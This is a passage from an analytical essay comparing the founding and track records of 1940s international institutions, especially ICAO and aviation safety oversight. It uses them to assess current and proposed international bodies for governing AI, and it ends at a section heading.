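In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and crashed, killing 73 people. Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began checking whether foreign regulators met ICAO's standards. It puts countries whose regulators meet them in Category 1 and the others in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. These limits apply to every airline in the country, however well run. Rating a country's regulator instead of each firm is a form of jurisdictional certification, which some proposals for AI have borrowed.

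The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. One of the accidents that led to the list was a 2004 crash in Egypt that killed 148 people, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already barred the airline, but few of the passengers could have known that. The EU can ban a single airline or all the airlines of a country. It banned every Indonesian airline in 2007, cleared the first four in 2009 and took the last off the list in 2018, after a long effort by Indonesia to improve its oversight.

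Thailand shows how an ICAO audit and these market sanctions can work together. Early in 2015 ICAO found that the Thai regulator had been certifying airlines without proper checks. Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights, and in December the FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2. The government set up a new regulator, which re-examined the airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025. That autumn Thailand received a preliminary audit score of 91.35% in the areas its regulator controls, according to Asian Aviation's *CAAT* (2025).

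A downgrade can hurt airlines that may have done nothing wrong. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023, while travel was recovering from the pandemic. Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States, so American competitors could take the growth. Mexico changed its aviation law in 2023 to strengthen its regulator. Governments that lose access to a large market tend to act, though it is hard to separate the effect of a downgrade from that of ICAO's findings and criticism at home.

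The threat of losing access to foreign airspace gives governments less reason to improve safety oversight when their airlines have little access to lose. The EU has banned airlines based in the Democratic Republic of the Congo since its air safety list began, which protects European passengers but has not fixed the Congolese regulator. The threat also had little effect on Russia. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russia kept hundreds of leased foreign aircraft and put them on its own register, and ICAO issued a safety warning. The EU added Russian airlines to its list, but it had already closed its airspace to them.

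Private companies also add some pressure. Firms that lease out aircraft often require airlines to maintain the planes to American or European standards, so that another airline can take them over later. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs its own audits. InTravel Report (2026) gives a 2025 accident rate of 0.98 per million flights for airlines on IATA's audit register and 2.55 for the rest. Well-run airlines are more likely to seek an audit, so this difference doesn't show that the audit made them safer.

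### How much safer flying has become

Barnett measures the risk that a passenger boarding a flight will die in an accident or attack. MIT News' *Study* gives his worldwide figures.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
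| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times, over a shorter interval |

Passengers in 2018–2022 were about 39 times safer than those fifty years earlier, but the gains were uneven. In the two safer groups of countries, the risk was about 1 in 80 million. In the third group, it was 36.5 times that of the safest, or about 1 in 2.2 million, roughly the world average around the turn of the century.

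ICAO reported in July 2026 that scheduled airlines had four fatal accidents on about 38 million flights in 2025, down from ten in 2024. Deaths still rose from 296 to 387, because one Air India crash in Ahmedabad killed 260 people. IATA, which uses different criteria, counted eight fatal accidents. One year is weak evidence about safety when accidents are this rare. TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026) reports that IATA's five-year average improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

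ICAO has tried to show the effect of its audits by comparing actual fatal accidents with the number expected at the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999. The gap is large, but the comparison assumes that flying would have stopped getting safer in 1999 without the audits. Barnett's figures make that very unlikely, since the risk was already falling by roughly half each decade before the audits. The improvement sped up in 2008–2017, when ICAO was publishing its audit results and the EU was banning airlines, but airlines were also replacing older aircraft then. ICAO gives part of the credit to technology and other oversight measures.

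National regulators account for much of the gain in rich countries. In the late 1990s the FAA set a goal of cutting the death rate on American airlines by 80% by 2007. Barnett (2019) calculated that the risk per flight fell by 95%, from 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–1996 to 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–2015. He suggested that training, collision-prevention systems, and the work of the FAA and the American accident investigators contributed to the worldwide improvement.

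The history of those collision systems, which warn pilots of nearby aircraft and tell them to climb or descend, suggests what ICAO adds. The United States, the leading regulator, required them on large airliners by the end of 1993. ICAO did not invent them and made them a worldwide standard for large aircraft only from 2003, but a worldwide standard helps because the system works best when both aircraft carry it and both crews know how to respond. Manufacturers would probably have spread much of the technology without ICAO, but they could not have got every country to use compatible radio procedures and licences. ICAO therefore probably deserves a little of the credit for safety in the richest countries, and more for making international flying workable and helping other countries catch up.

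### Flights KAL 007 and MH17

ICAO has been much less successful when governments attack airliners. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet territory, and killed all 269 people on board. The Soviet navy recovered the flight recorders and kept this secret for nearly ten years. In 1993, after Russia handed over the recorders, a second ICAO investigation confirmed that the crew had made a navigation error.

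ICAO's members responded quickly to the attack, adopting an amendment to the Convention on 10 May 1984. The new Article 3 bis, reproduced in ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), requires every state to "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight" and not to endanger lives when it intercepts an aircraft. Unlike a standard, an amendment to the Convention needs ratification, so Article 3 bis took effect only in October 1998, and only for states that had ratified it. In 1988, before it took effect, an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

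The downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 led to the first legal test of Article 3 bis. A missile destroyed the plane over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council in March 2022. On 12 May 2025 the Council found in their favour, and ICAO said it was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. The two governments then asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate with them and to supervise the talks, according to Bernama's *Netherlands, Australia Urge ICAO to Press Russia Into Talks Over MH17 Crash* (2025).

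Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. It argued that the Convention "does not apply to situations of armed conflict" and that investigators had ignored its evidence, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025). Under Article 86 of the Convention, an appeal suspends such a ruling until the court decides. If Russia loses and still refuses to comply, the Assembly can suspend Russia's vote, which is about the strongest penalty ICAO has against a government.

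Nine days after Russia appealed, ICAO's members declined to elect it to the Council, as they had in 2022. The ruling gave the victims' families an official finding of responsibility, but it had taken almost eleven years. In 2022, a Dutch court had also convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian of murder, but Russia refuses to extradite its citizens. The founders left military aircraft and wartime conduct largely outside the Convention, and after forty years of amendments and interpretation, ICAO still has little power over either.

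### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people and exposing a problem within the safety system. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading made flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had approved the design in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. An international review later found that the FAA's engineers had not fully understood the software.

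Article 33 covers each aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which the country of registration issues. That certificate depends on an earlier design certificate, normally issued by the manufacturer's home country. Other regulators usually accept the design certificate after limited checks, often under bilateral agreements, and most could not repeat the work themselves. Indonesia and Ethiopia relied on the FAA's certification, so its mistake affected them too.

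ICAO's audits were unlikely to catch this. The United States scored well above the world average, and auditors check whether a regulator has a sound process for approving designs, not whether its engineers judged a particular piece of software correctly.

After the second 737 MAX crash, other regulators grounded the aircraft without waiting for the FAA. China did so on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The EU's regulator did its own review and test flights before clearing it in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. European officials have also examined later Boeing designs more closely. Mutual recognition continued, partly because no regulator had the staff to replace it, but the larger regulators now check more for themselves.

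### Taiwan

ICAO's political rules also exclude Taiwan, one of Asia's busier aviation centres. The Republic of China signed the Convention in 1944, when its government still ruled the mainland. In November 1971, shortly after the UN gave China's seat to Beijing, ICAO did the same. Taiwan attended one ICAO Assembly as a guest, in 2013, but ICAO did not invite it in 2016, after Taiwanese voters elected a president whom Beijing distrusted.

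Taiwan controls a large area of airspace that international airlines use heavily, yet it has no vote on ICAO standards and no seat on the expert panels, and ICAO does not audit it. Its officials often learn of changes through other governments or industry bodies. In January 2018 China opened a route for northbound flights near the middle of the Taiwan Strait without Taiwan's agreement, and Taiwan had no standing to bring a dispute to the ICAO Council.

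So far this has not made flying in Taiwan noticeably more dangerous. Taiwan writes ICAO's standards into its own regulations, because its airlines could hardly operate abroad otherwise, and the FAA rates its regulator Category 1. Barnett places Taiwan in his second group of countries, where the risk of death in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million.

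## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Governments made seven attempts in the 1940s to write lasting international rules, counting GATT separately from the trade organisation it stood in for. Five of them worked for decades. The other two, the trade organisation and the plan for nuclear control, never started. They are useful for comparison because a feature shared by all five successes is weak evidence of why they worked if the failures had it too.

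The years in the table are counted from the first full draft, and deciding which draft that is takes some judgement. For the UN it is the text Roosevelt received in March 1943, and for ICAO it is Canada's draft convention of spring 1944.

| | Years from draft to entry into force | Main drafters | Major power outside | Scope | Voting rule | Means of compliance | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
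| UN | 2½ | United States, Britain | None | Peace and security, plus most other subjects | Majority, with five vetoes | Security Council sanctions or force | Cannot act against a permanent member |
| IMF and World Bank | 4 | United States, Britain | Soviet Union | Currencies and loans | Weighted | Loss of the right to borrow | Fixed exchange rates broke down in 1971 |
| ICAO | 3 | United States, Britain, Canada | Soviet Union, until 1970 | Civil aviation, mostly technical | Two thirds of the Council for standards | Other states can shut out airlines | No agreement on air trade |
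| NATO | 1½ | United States, Canada, five European states | Soviet Union, by design | Defence of members in Europe and North America | Consensus | Trust, and American troops in Europe | Vague promise, uneven spending |
| GATT | 1, provisionally | United States, Britain | Soviet Union | Tariffs on goods | One vote each, usually consensus | Retaliation against exports | Left out most farming and textiles |
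| Trade organisation | Never | United States, Britain | United States, Soviet Union | Tariffs, jobs, investment, commodities, cartels | One vote each | Retaliation, with its approval | Congress never voted on it |
| Nuclear control | Never | United States | Soviet Union | All dangerous atomic work, from the mines onward | No veto over punishment | International ownership, inspection, punishment | Neither side would give up its advantage first |

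All five successes went from draft to operation in four years or less. By comparison, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020). The paper also notes that GATT's founders needed eight months in 1947 to cut tariffs by 26%, while the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986 and ended with 125 parties, took 91 months to cut them by 38%. Negotiations in the 1940s moved quickly partly because there were few governments whose agreement really mattered.

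### Testing the usual explanations

People usually attribute the successes of the 1940s to some mix of six conditions. The last row below adds a seventh, which the failures suggest.

| Condition | UN | IMF and World Bank | ICAO | NATO | GATT | Trade organisation | Nuclear control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent great war | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One dominant state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
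| Draft ready before the main talks | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early work on ratification | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not needed | No | Partly |
| Narrow scope | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Escape clauses | Yes, mainly for five states | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could work without the Soviet Union | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The war, American dominance and ready drafts were present in both failures, so they cannot explain why the other five succeeded. They may still have been necessary. Governments founded unusually many organisations in the years after both world wars, probably because the old arrangements had visibly collapsed. But the superpowers negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s without a world war to prompt them. A ready draft seems to affect a body's design more than whether it is created. American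 drafts shaped most of the UN Charter, but American officials also had detailed texts for the trade charter and for nuclear control, both of which failed.

The trade organisation differed from the other cases in its lack of early work to secure ratification. Members of Congress from both parties sat in the American delegations at Bretton Woods, Chicago and San Francisco, and Vandenberg's resolution prepared the Senate for NATO. The trade charter had no such backing. GATT did not need it, because Truman could accept the agreement without a new vote in Congress. According to Cihon and colleagues, negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change also avoided the need for a Senate vote, by weakening the agreement's legal obligations so that an American president could join without one.

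Pleasing Congress can also make it harder to get other countries to agree, though. Truman picked Baruch partly because Congress trusted him, and Baruch's terms made a Soviet refusal even more likely. Domestic politics in Washington could defeat the trade charter, but in the nuclear talks Stalin was harder to persuade than Congress.

Narrow scope helped most of the successes. The trade charter would have imposed obligations on five subjects at once, which gave almost every American lobby something to dislike. The UN is the exception. It covers nearly everything, but outside the Security Council it mostly makes recommendations, so a government could join without worrying much about what the Assembly might decide on education or health.

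Every success had an escape clause: the veto, the IMF's transition period, ICAO's right to file a difference, the words "as it deems necessary" in NATO's treaty, and GATT's allowance for existing laws. Of the failures, Baruch's plan had no escape clause, while the trade charter had many, and American business groups complained about them. An escape clause may therefore be nearly essential to getting rival or nervous governments to sign, but it does not ensure that a legislature will approve the treaty.

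The cases also differ in whether each body got the states it needed. The Soviet Union stayed out of the IMF, ICAO, NATO and GATT at the start, and all four could do their work without it. The UN needed the Soviet Union and secured its membership with the veto. Nuclear control needed it too, but the Americans offered nothing that Stalin valued as much as a bomb. The trade organisation lost the United States, the one country that no economic body of the 1940s could do without. A planner could have worked out in advance which states each body needed, so this explanation is not quite circular.

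On this reading, founding an institution required the consent of every indispensable state, terms those states could accept, and a way to get the agreement through the US Congress. Seven cases can't establish a rule, and these seven aren't independent, because the same government led all of them within about eight years, often through the same people. Several other explanations would probably fit as well.

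### Why would a dominant state bind itself?

None of this explains why the United States accepted any rules in 1945, when it could have done much as it liked. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) describes three things a state can do with the power it suddenly gains by winning a great war. It can dominate other states, withdraw, or try to use its advantage to build an order that they accept.

The argument for the last option is that power declines, and a leading state that writes the rules while it is strong can keep benefiting from them when it is weaker. To get other states to sign, it has to calm their fears that it will dominate or abandon them, which it does by accepting some limits on itself. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, because a state that loses one dispute knows it has not lost everything. He expects such bargains when the gap in power is wide and the states are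 democracies, whose commitments he thinks are harder to undo.

The argument fits NATO well. Western Europeans feared American withdrawal at least as much as American control, and they got a treaty, then a headquarters and troops. It also fits the nuclear talks, where the gap in power was wide but one of the two main parties was a dictatorship. It fits the trade organisation less well, because the power gap was just as wide and most of the important members were democracies, yet the United States still refused to join.

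Many realists, who explain world politics mainly by power, expected America's alliances to weaken once the Soviet threat had gone. Ikenberry replied in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* that they had not weakened and were unlikely to. Part of his evidence comes from the end of the Cold War, when, he argues, Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness.

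But Ikenberry concedes that the United States tried to lock others in while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". It had a veto in the Security Council, enough votes to block major changes at the IMF, and the right to decide for itself what NATO's Article 5 required. Nixon dropped the promise to sell gold in 1971, when it became inconvenient.

This is the core of Schweller's objection in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*. He thinks institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". If a strong state controls an institution, the institution can bind weak states but not the state that controls it, and if no strong state controls it, it has no means of binding powerful states. Schweller attributes the calm among Western democracies to their shared goals and trust in American intentions, and sees the institutions as a result of that peace rather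 than its cause.

In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, Robert Jervis, Henry Nau and Schweller continued the argument in letters. Nau pointed out that Ikenberry's own causes are the power gap and the kind of states involved, so the institutions themselves explain less. Jervis agreed with Schweller that an institution rarely stops a great power at the moment of decision, but thought he had missed what happens earlier: officials get used to working together, domestic groups come to depend on the arrangement, and governments build some tools and neglect others. Jervis gives NATO and its Nuclear Planning Group much of the credit for the fact that West Germany never built nuclear weapons. Lower tariffs under GATT created exporters who wanted tariffs to fall further.

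The evidence fits Jervis's position best. American conduct since 2025 supports Schweller's doubts, because membership did not stop the United States from leaving UN bodies or threatening an ally's territory. Yet the Pentagon scaled back its planned troop cuts in Europe partly because it had come to rely on bases there, which it has only because of the alliance. Ikenberry's theory is more convincing about why weaker states signed in the 1940s than about what restrains the strongest state now.

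### Survivors are a biased sample

People who look for precedents tend to find the bodies that still exist. Few cite the Inter-American Coffee Board, which closed in 1948, or the secretariat that eight European countries and the United States set up in 1902 to standardise drug names, which had closed by the end of the First World War.

Between 1815 and 2005, governments founded 561 intergovernmental organisations with at least three members and a permanent office. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39%, had ceased to exist. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within 20 years. The 39% figure overstates the rate of failure, because 61 of the 218 had a successor, as the League of Nations did in the UN, and about 40 merged with or joined another body.

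An organisation's chances of survival vary greatly by type. European organisations have been about seven times as likely to die as global ones. Technical bodies and those with a very general purpose die least often. Security bodies die most often, at least when those that had a successor are excluded. Organisations with more members also tend to last longer, though this may be partly because successful organisations attract members.

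ICAO's survival is therefore not very surprising. It is technical and nearly universal, like the International Telecommunication Union, which dates from 1865, and the Universal Postal Union, from 1874. The UN is general and global. NATO's 77 years are harder to explain than ICAO's 79, because NATO is a security body with restricted membership, the type least likely to last, and it outlived the enemy it was founded against. The pattern also qualifies the case for narrow scope, which seems to help governments agree but does not obviously help an organisation last.

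Staying open is a low standard. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organisations that promoted free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met and its members traded at least as much as predicted by a gravity model, the kind Rose used to test GATT. She called it a zombie if it kept operating but its members traded less than predicted. About 52% were classed as alive, 38% as zombies and 10% as dead. Her share of dead organisations is lower than 39% partly because she classified each one year by year, so an organisation that worked for thirty years and then closed counts mostly as alive.

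Gray's explanation is staffing. Organisations did better when their officials had real autonomy and when the headquarters was somewhere people wanted to live. She measured the appeal of each location by the hardship pay the US State Department gives its staff there. The Caribbean trade body CARICOM put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly well off, and it struggled to recruit senior staff as crime and poverty grew. The measure is rough, since hardship posts tend to be in places where cooperation is difficult for other reasons. She allowed for members' incomes and conflicts between them, but that may not remove the problem.

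Parts of an active organisation can also go dormant, as the UN's Military Staff Committee and the WTO's appeals body did. The IMF lost its main job in 1971 and took on another. A later policy brief by Gray treats this kind of change as a separate category.

### Do treaties change what states do?

An active organisation may still fail to achieve its purpose. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) summarises a 2022 review of 224 studies of treaties' effects, which combined the results of the 82 best. Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. In these other fields, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Complaints procedures, oversight and transparency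 did not seem to help. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have weaker effects.

The title somewhat overstates the evidence. The average effect across very different treaties can be zero even if some of them work, and security treaties are hard to study because the wars they are supposed to prevent are rare. Some individual results are also odd. The reviewers found that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, but nearly every country has joined it, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

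The cases fit the broad pattern. GATT and the IMF, which dealt in trade and money, could take something valuable from a member that broke the rules. ICAO's audits are a form of transparency, and they have had the most effect where the FAA or the European Union acted on similar findings.

Defenders of international law often answer that states keep most of their treaty promises with hardly any enforcement. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in the early 1990s that most violations come from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, so help and discussion work better than punishment.

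Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but dispute that this is good news about cooperation. They imagine a school board member who compares the orchestras of two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that her own orchestra has switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and they tend to avoid those they expect to break.

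The missing information is depth, which Downs and his colleagues define as how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Deeper agreements are worth more to everyone, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. Suppose a shallow agreement is worth 3 a year to each of two states, and a state that cheats gains an extra 2 before the other notices. If the other state suspends the agreement for one year, the cheat loses 3, more than the 2 it gained. Now suppose a deeper agreement is worth 5 a year and cheating brings an extra 12. The suspension has to last three years for the loss to exceed the gain. In their own model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A punishment of two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even a permanent punishment cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

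Arms control and trade both suggest that more ambitious agreements need stronger enforcement. An American-Soviet agreement of 1972 was easy to keep because it froze the number of land-based missile launchers at about what each side already had or was building. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious but had no enforcement, and several signatories broke it. One Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than Japan had announced. In trade, GATT's members authorised retaliation only once, but when governments agreed on much more demanding rules in the 1990s, they also made retaliation nearly automatic.

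The argument applies only where a state gains by cheating. An airline gains nothing by using a radio frequency that controllers don't monitor, so ICAO can have detailed technical standards with little punishment for breaking them. Downs and his colleagues also admit that the treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts in weapons without enforcement clauses. They suspect the cuts were shallower than they look, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing.

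High compliance with NATO's treaty is weak evidence for similar reasons, since an ally that decides for itself what action is necessary can hardly violate it. Baruch's plan was by far the deepest agreement proposed in the 1940s. He was right that it needed severe punishment for violations, though abolishing the veto would not have provided it.

### Unanimity, majority or weighted votes

Founders also have to decide when members can be outvoted. In *Voting rules in international organizations*, Posner and Alan Sykes describe a "bewildering variety" of voting rules and explain much of it by two costs. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and exploitation costs are what members lose when others outvote them. Raising the required majority increases decision costs and lowers exploitation costs.

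Unanimous agreement gets much harder to reach as membership grows. Suppose each member has a 90% chance of supporting a proposal, independently of the others. A body of 12 that needs unanimity would pass 28% of proposals, and one of 32, the size of NATO today, would pass about 3%. If only five members had a veto and the rest voted by simple majority, about 59% would pass. Real governments bargain and rarely put forward a proposal they expect to lose, so NATO agrees on far more than 3%, but the bargaining takes more work as membership grows.

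Forethought reports that in a sample of 266 organisations from the decades after the war, about 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. Daniel Blake and Autumn Payton, whose data cover about 300 bodies founded since 1944, found that how democratic the founders were made no significant difference to the choice of voting rule. Posner and Sykes expect groups of rich, similar states to accept lower voting thresholds because they have less to fear from one another's votes. NATO does not fit this pattern, presumably because being outvoted about a war is much more serious than being outvoted about a budget.

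Weighted voting encourages powerful states to join, but weaker states risk being permanently outvoted and tend to comply less. It works best where members agree on what to measure, usually money or trade. Even then, the results can look lopsided. Druschke and Nievas calculate that a citizen of a rich country has about 14 times as much voting power in the IMF as a citizen of a poorer one. They also argue that the IMF shows the opposite of what Olson and Zeckhauser found in alliances, because poor members give up a larger share of their income for less control.

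A dominant state sometimes accepts less control than it could have had. The United States could have built a satellite communications system alone in the 1960s, but it chose to work through an international body, Intelsat, for the goodwill. Under the interim rules, major decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If they held out for 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the Americans could reach without them. A dominant state may also stay out of a body that offers it too little control. Forethought tentatively suggests that the International Seabed Authority, set up to govern deep-sea mining, lost the United States as a member because developing countries would not accept weighted votes.

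ICAO's founders let the Council adopt standards without unanimity and let any government opt out of them. This made standards easier to adopt without binding governments to rules they opposed. The arrangement works because a country that opts out mostly affects its own airlines. It would have been useless for nuclear control, where a single state that opted out could have built a bomb.

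## AI bodies and proposals that borrow from these models

By December 2026 governments had created a UN scientific panel on AI, a UN forum for discussing it and a treaty organisation based in Shanghai. None of the three has any announced power to inspect companies that train frontier AI, or to stop them. Researchers, companies and a few governments have proposed stronger bodies, most of which borrow from the institutions of the 1940s or from later nuclear agreements. AI already has the beginnings of what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single body in charge.

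| Body or proposal | Model | Left out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | ICAO, with trade sanctions added | Military AI | Academic proposal from 2023 |
| Shared standards led by the United States | ICAO | Licences, audits, penalties | Company proposal from September 2026 |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | General Assembly | Binding decisions | Created in August 2025 |
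| World AI Cooperation Organization | A treaty body that sets standards, like ICAO | Inspection and penalties, as far as announced | 38 founding members; China has approved |
| Council of Europe convention | Human rights treaties | Defence and national security | The EU ratified in May 2026 |
| Agreement on advanced chips | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Universal access to the technology | Academic proposal from 2024 |
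| "Intelsat for AGI" | Intelsat, the satellite body of the 1960s | A founding seat for China | Research note from January 2026 |
| Halt led by the United States and China | Arms control treaties | International ownership of the dangerous plants | Research proposal |

### ICAO with sanctions attached

ICAO audits a country's regulator but leaves it to other governments to decide what to do about a bad result. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would join the two. It would work in four steps:

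1. Governments agree on minimum standards for how a country should regulate frontier AI.
2. The organisation checks each country's regulatory system and certifies the country if it meets the standards. It does not certify firms or models.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries.
4. Certified countries can also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified ones.

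The trade bans could be optional at first and later become a condition of certification. A government that kept trading with an uncertified country would then lose its own certificate. Normally each government hopes others will bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but under this rule governments could avoid punishing one only by acting together.

Suppose a country exports $100 million of AI products a year, and meeting the standards would cost it $5 million. It does better to join only once certified countries buy more than $5 million of its exports, so each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. This incentive is weaker for the United States and China, which have huge home markets and could lose most foreign sales of AI without losing the industry. If either stayed out, the others would have to choose between its AI products and the organisation, and many would probably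 choose the products. The EU's bans on Congolese and Russian airlines had little effect on those countries' regulators for a similar reason.

The plan handles secrecy better than the Baruch Plan did. National regulators would oversee the companies, so foreign inspectors would not need to enter laboratories whose secrets other governments might want to steal. Countries without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them. But an audit of a regulator can miss a dangerous product, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The plan also excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could avoid the standards by bringing a frontier project under military control.

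Trager and colleagues hoped a summit would set a timetable and governments would agree on the organisation's structure within six months of the summit. They also suggested starting with a small group of governments if a wider one was too slow. Governments have since held several AI summits but have not founded such an organisation. Two of the researchers worked at Microsoft and most of the others at universities, but they did not write on behalf of their employers.

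### OpenAI's standards without licences

In May 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested that the United States use its lead in AI to build an international body that could include China. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) compared the idea to the IAEA. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a forum led by the United States. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules".

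The fullest version, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, followed on 21 September. It is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more of the work of developing their successors. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists three subjects for the standards: how to measure the share of a company's research that AI does by itself, which automated research should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents on a common severity scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run the work with national industry groups and the safety institutes of ten other countries, including Britain, India, Japan and Kenya but not China.

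OpenAI's proposed standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to put them into law. OpenAI cites aviation and financial stability as fields where countries share technical standards and keep national authority. The aviation comparison is only partly right, because ICAO's members face obligations even when they opt out of a standard. They must report doing so and submit to audits, and they risk losing recognition of their certificates. OpenAI's plan, as Constantin describes it, has no such requirements or penalties, so its standards would be closer to ICAO's recommended practices.

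OpenAI would be one of the first companies to need a licence if governments required them, so it has an obvious interest in standards without licences. Even so, a shared standard for incident reports would be useful. Governments could write the aircraft-tracking rules after flight MH370 because they knew which signals had failed. OpenAI cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a preview of the risks. If every company used its own scale, regulators could not tell whether such incidents were becoming more frequent.

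In a separate policy statement, OpenAI promised to argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. This goal is much more ambitious than shared measurements, and a voluntary standard is a weak tool for achieving it.

AI companies are also trying to regulate themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three are exploring a body modelled on the American regulator of brokers and investment firms, apparently the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That regulator is private, but it can fine or expel brokers, and federal law requires most of them to belong. Without a similar law, an AI body would depend on companies agreeing to be punished. The closest parallel in aviation would be IATA's safety audits.

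### What the UN has added

António Guterres told the Security Council in July 2023 that a new UN body for AI might draw on the IAEA, ICAO or the UN's climate science panel. So far the UN has created something like the climate panel. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly set up a panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's annual report, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

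Most governments supported this, for different reasons. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2025), Iraq, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, wanted them to have a full part in shaping the rules and fair access to the technology. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, expected the new bodies to pool knowledge and help poorer countries build expertise. The United States opposed the panel. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against.

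The panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military AI. Their design borrows the General Assembly's openness but not the Security Council's power to bind member states. American opposition matters less for a scientific panel than it would for an inspectorate, because scientists can read published research without Washington's consent. But companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier models, and the UN cannot make them share it.

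The Security Council has discussed AI several times. At its debate in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any attempt by international bodies to establish "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Council took up AI again in September 2026, and Altman was due to brief it on the 23rd, the day before Xi Jinping was to visit the White House.

In 2004 the Security Council ordered all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. It could in principle impose a similar duty to prevent criminals from using AI to make biological weapons, a threat all five permanent members have reason to fear. Limits on frontier models themselves are much less likely, since the United States and China lead in building them and each has a veto.

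In November 2026, in Barbados, Guterres called for a framework to deal with AI's risks within a year. That is a short deadline, since NATO's treaty took about a year and a half even though its twelve founders already agreed on the danger. Guterres's successor, who will have a shrinking budget, will have to decide whether to keep to the deadline.

### The Shanghai organisation and the European convention

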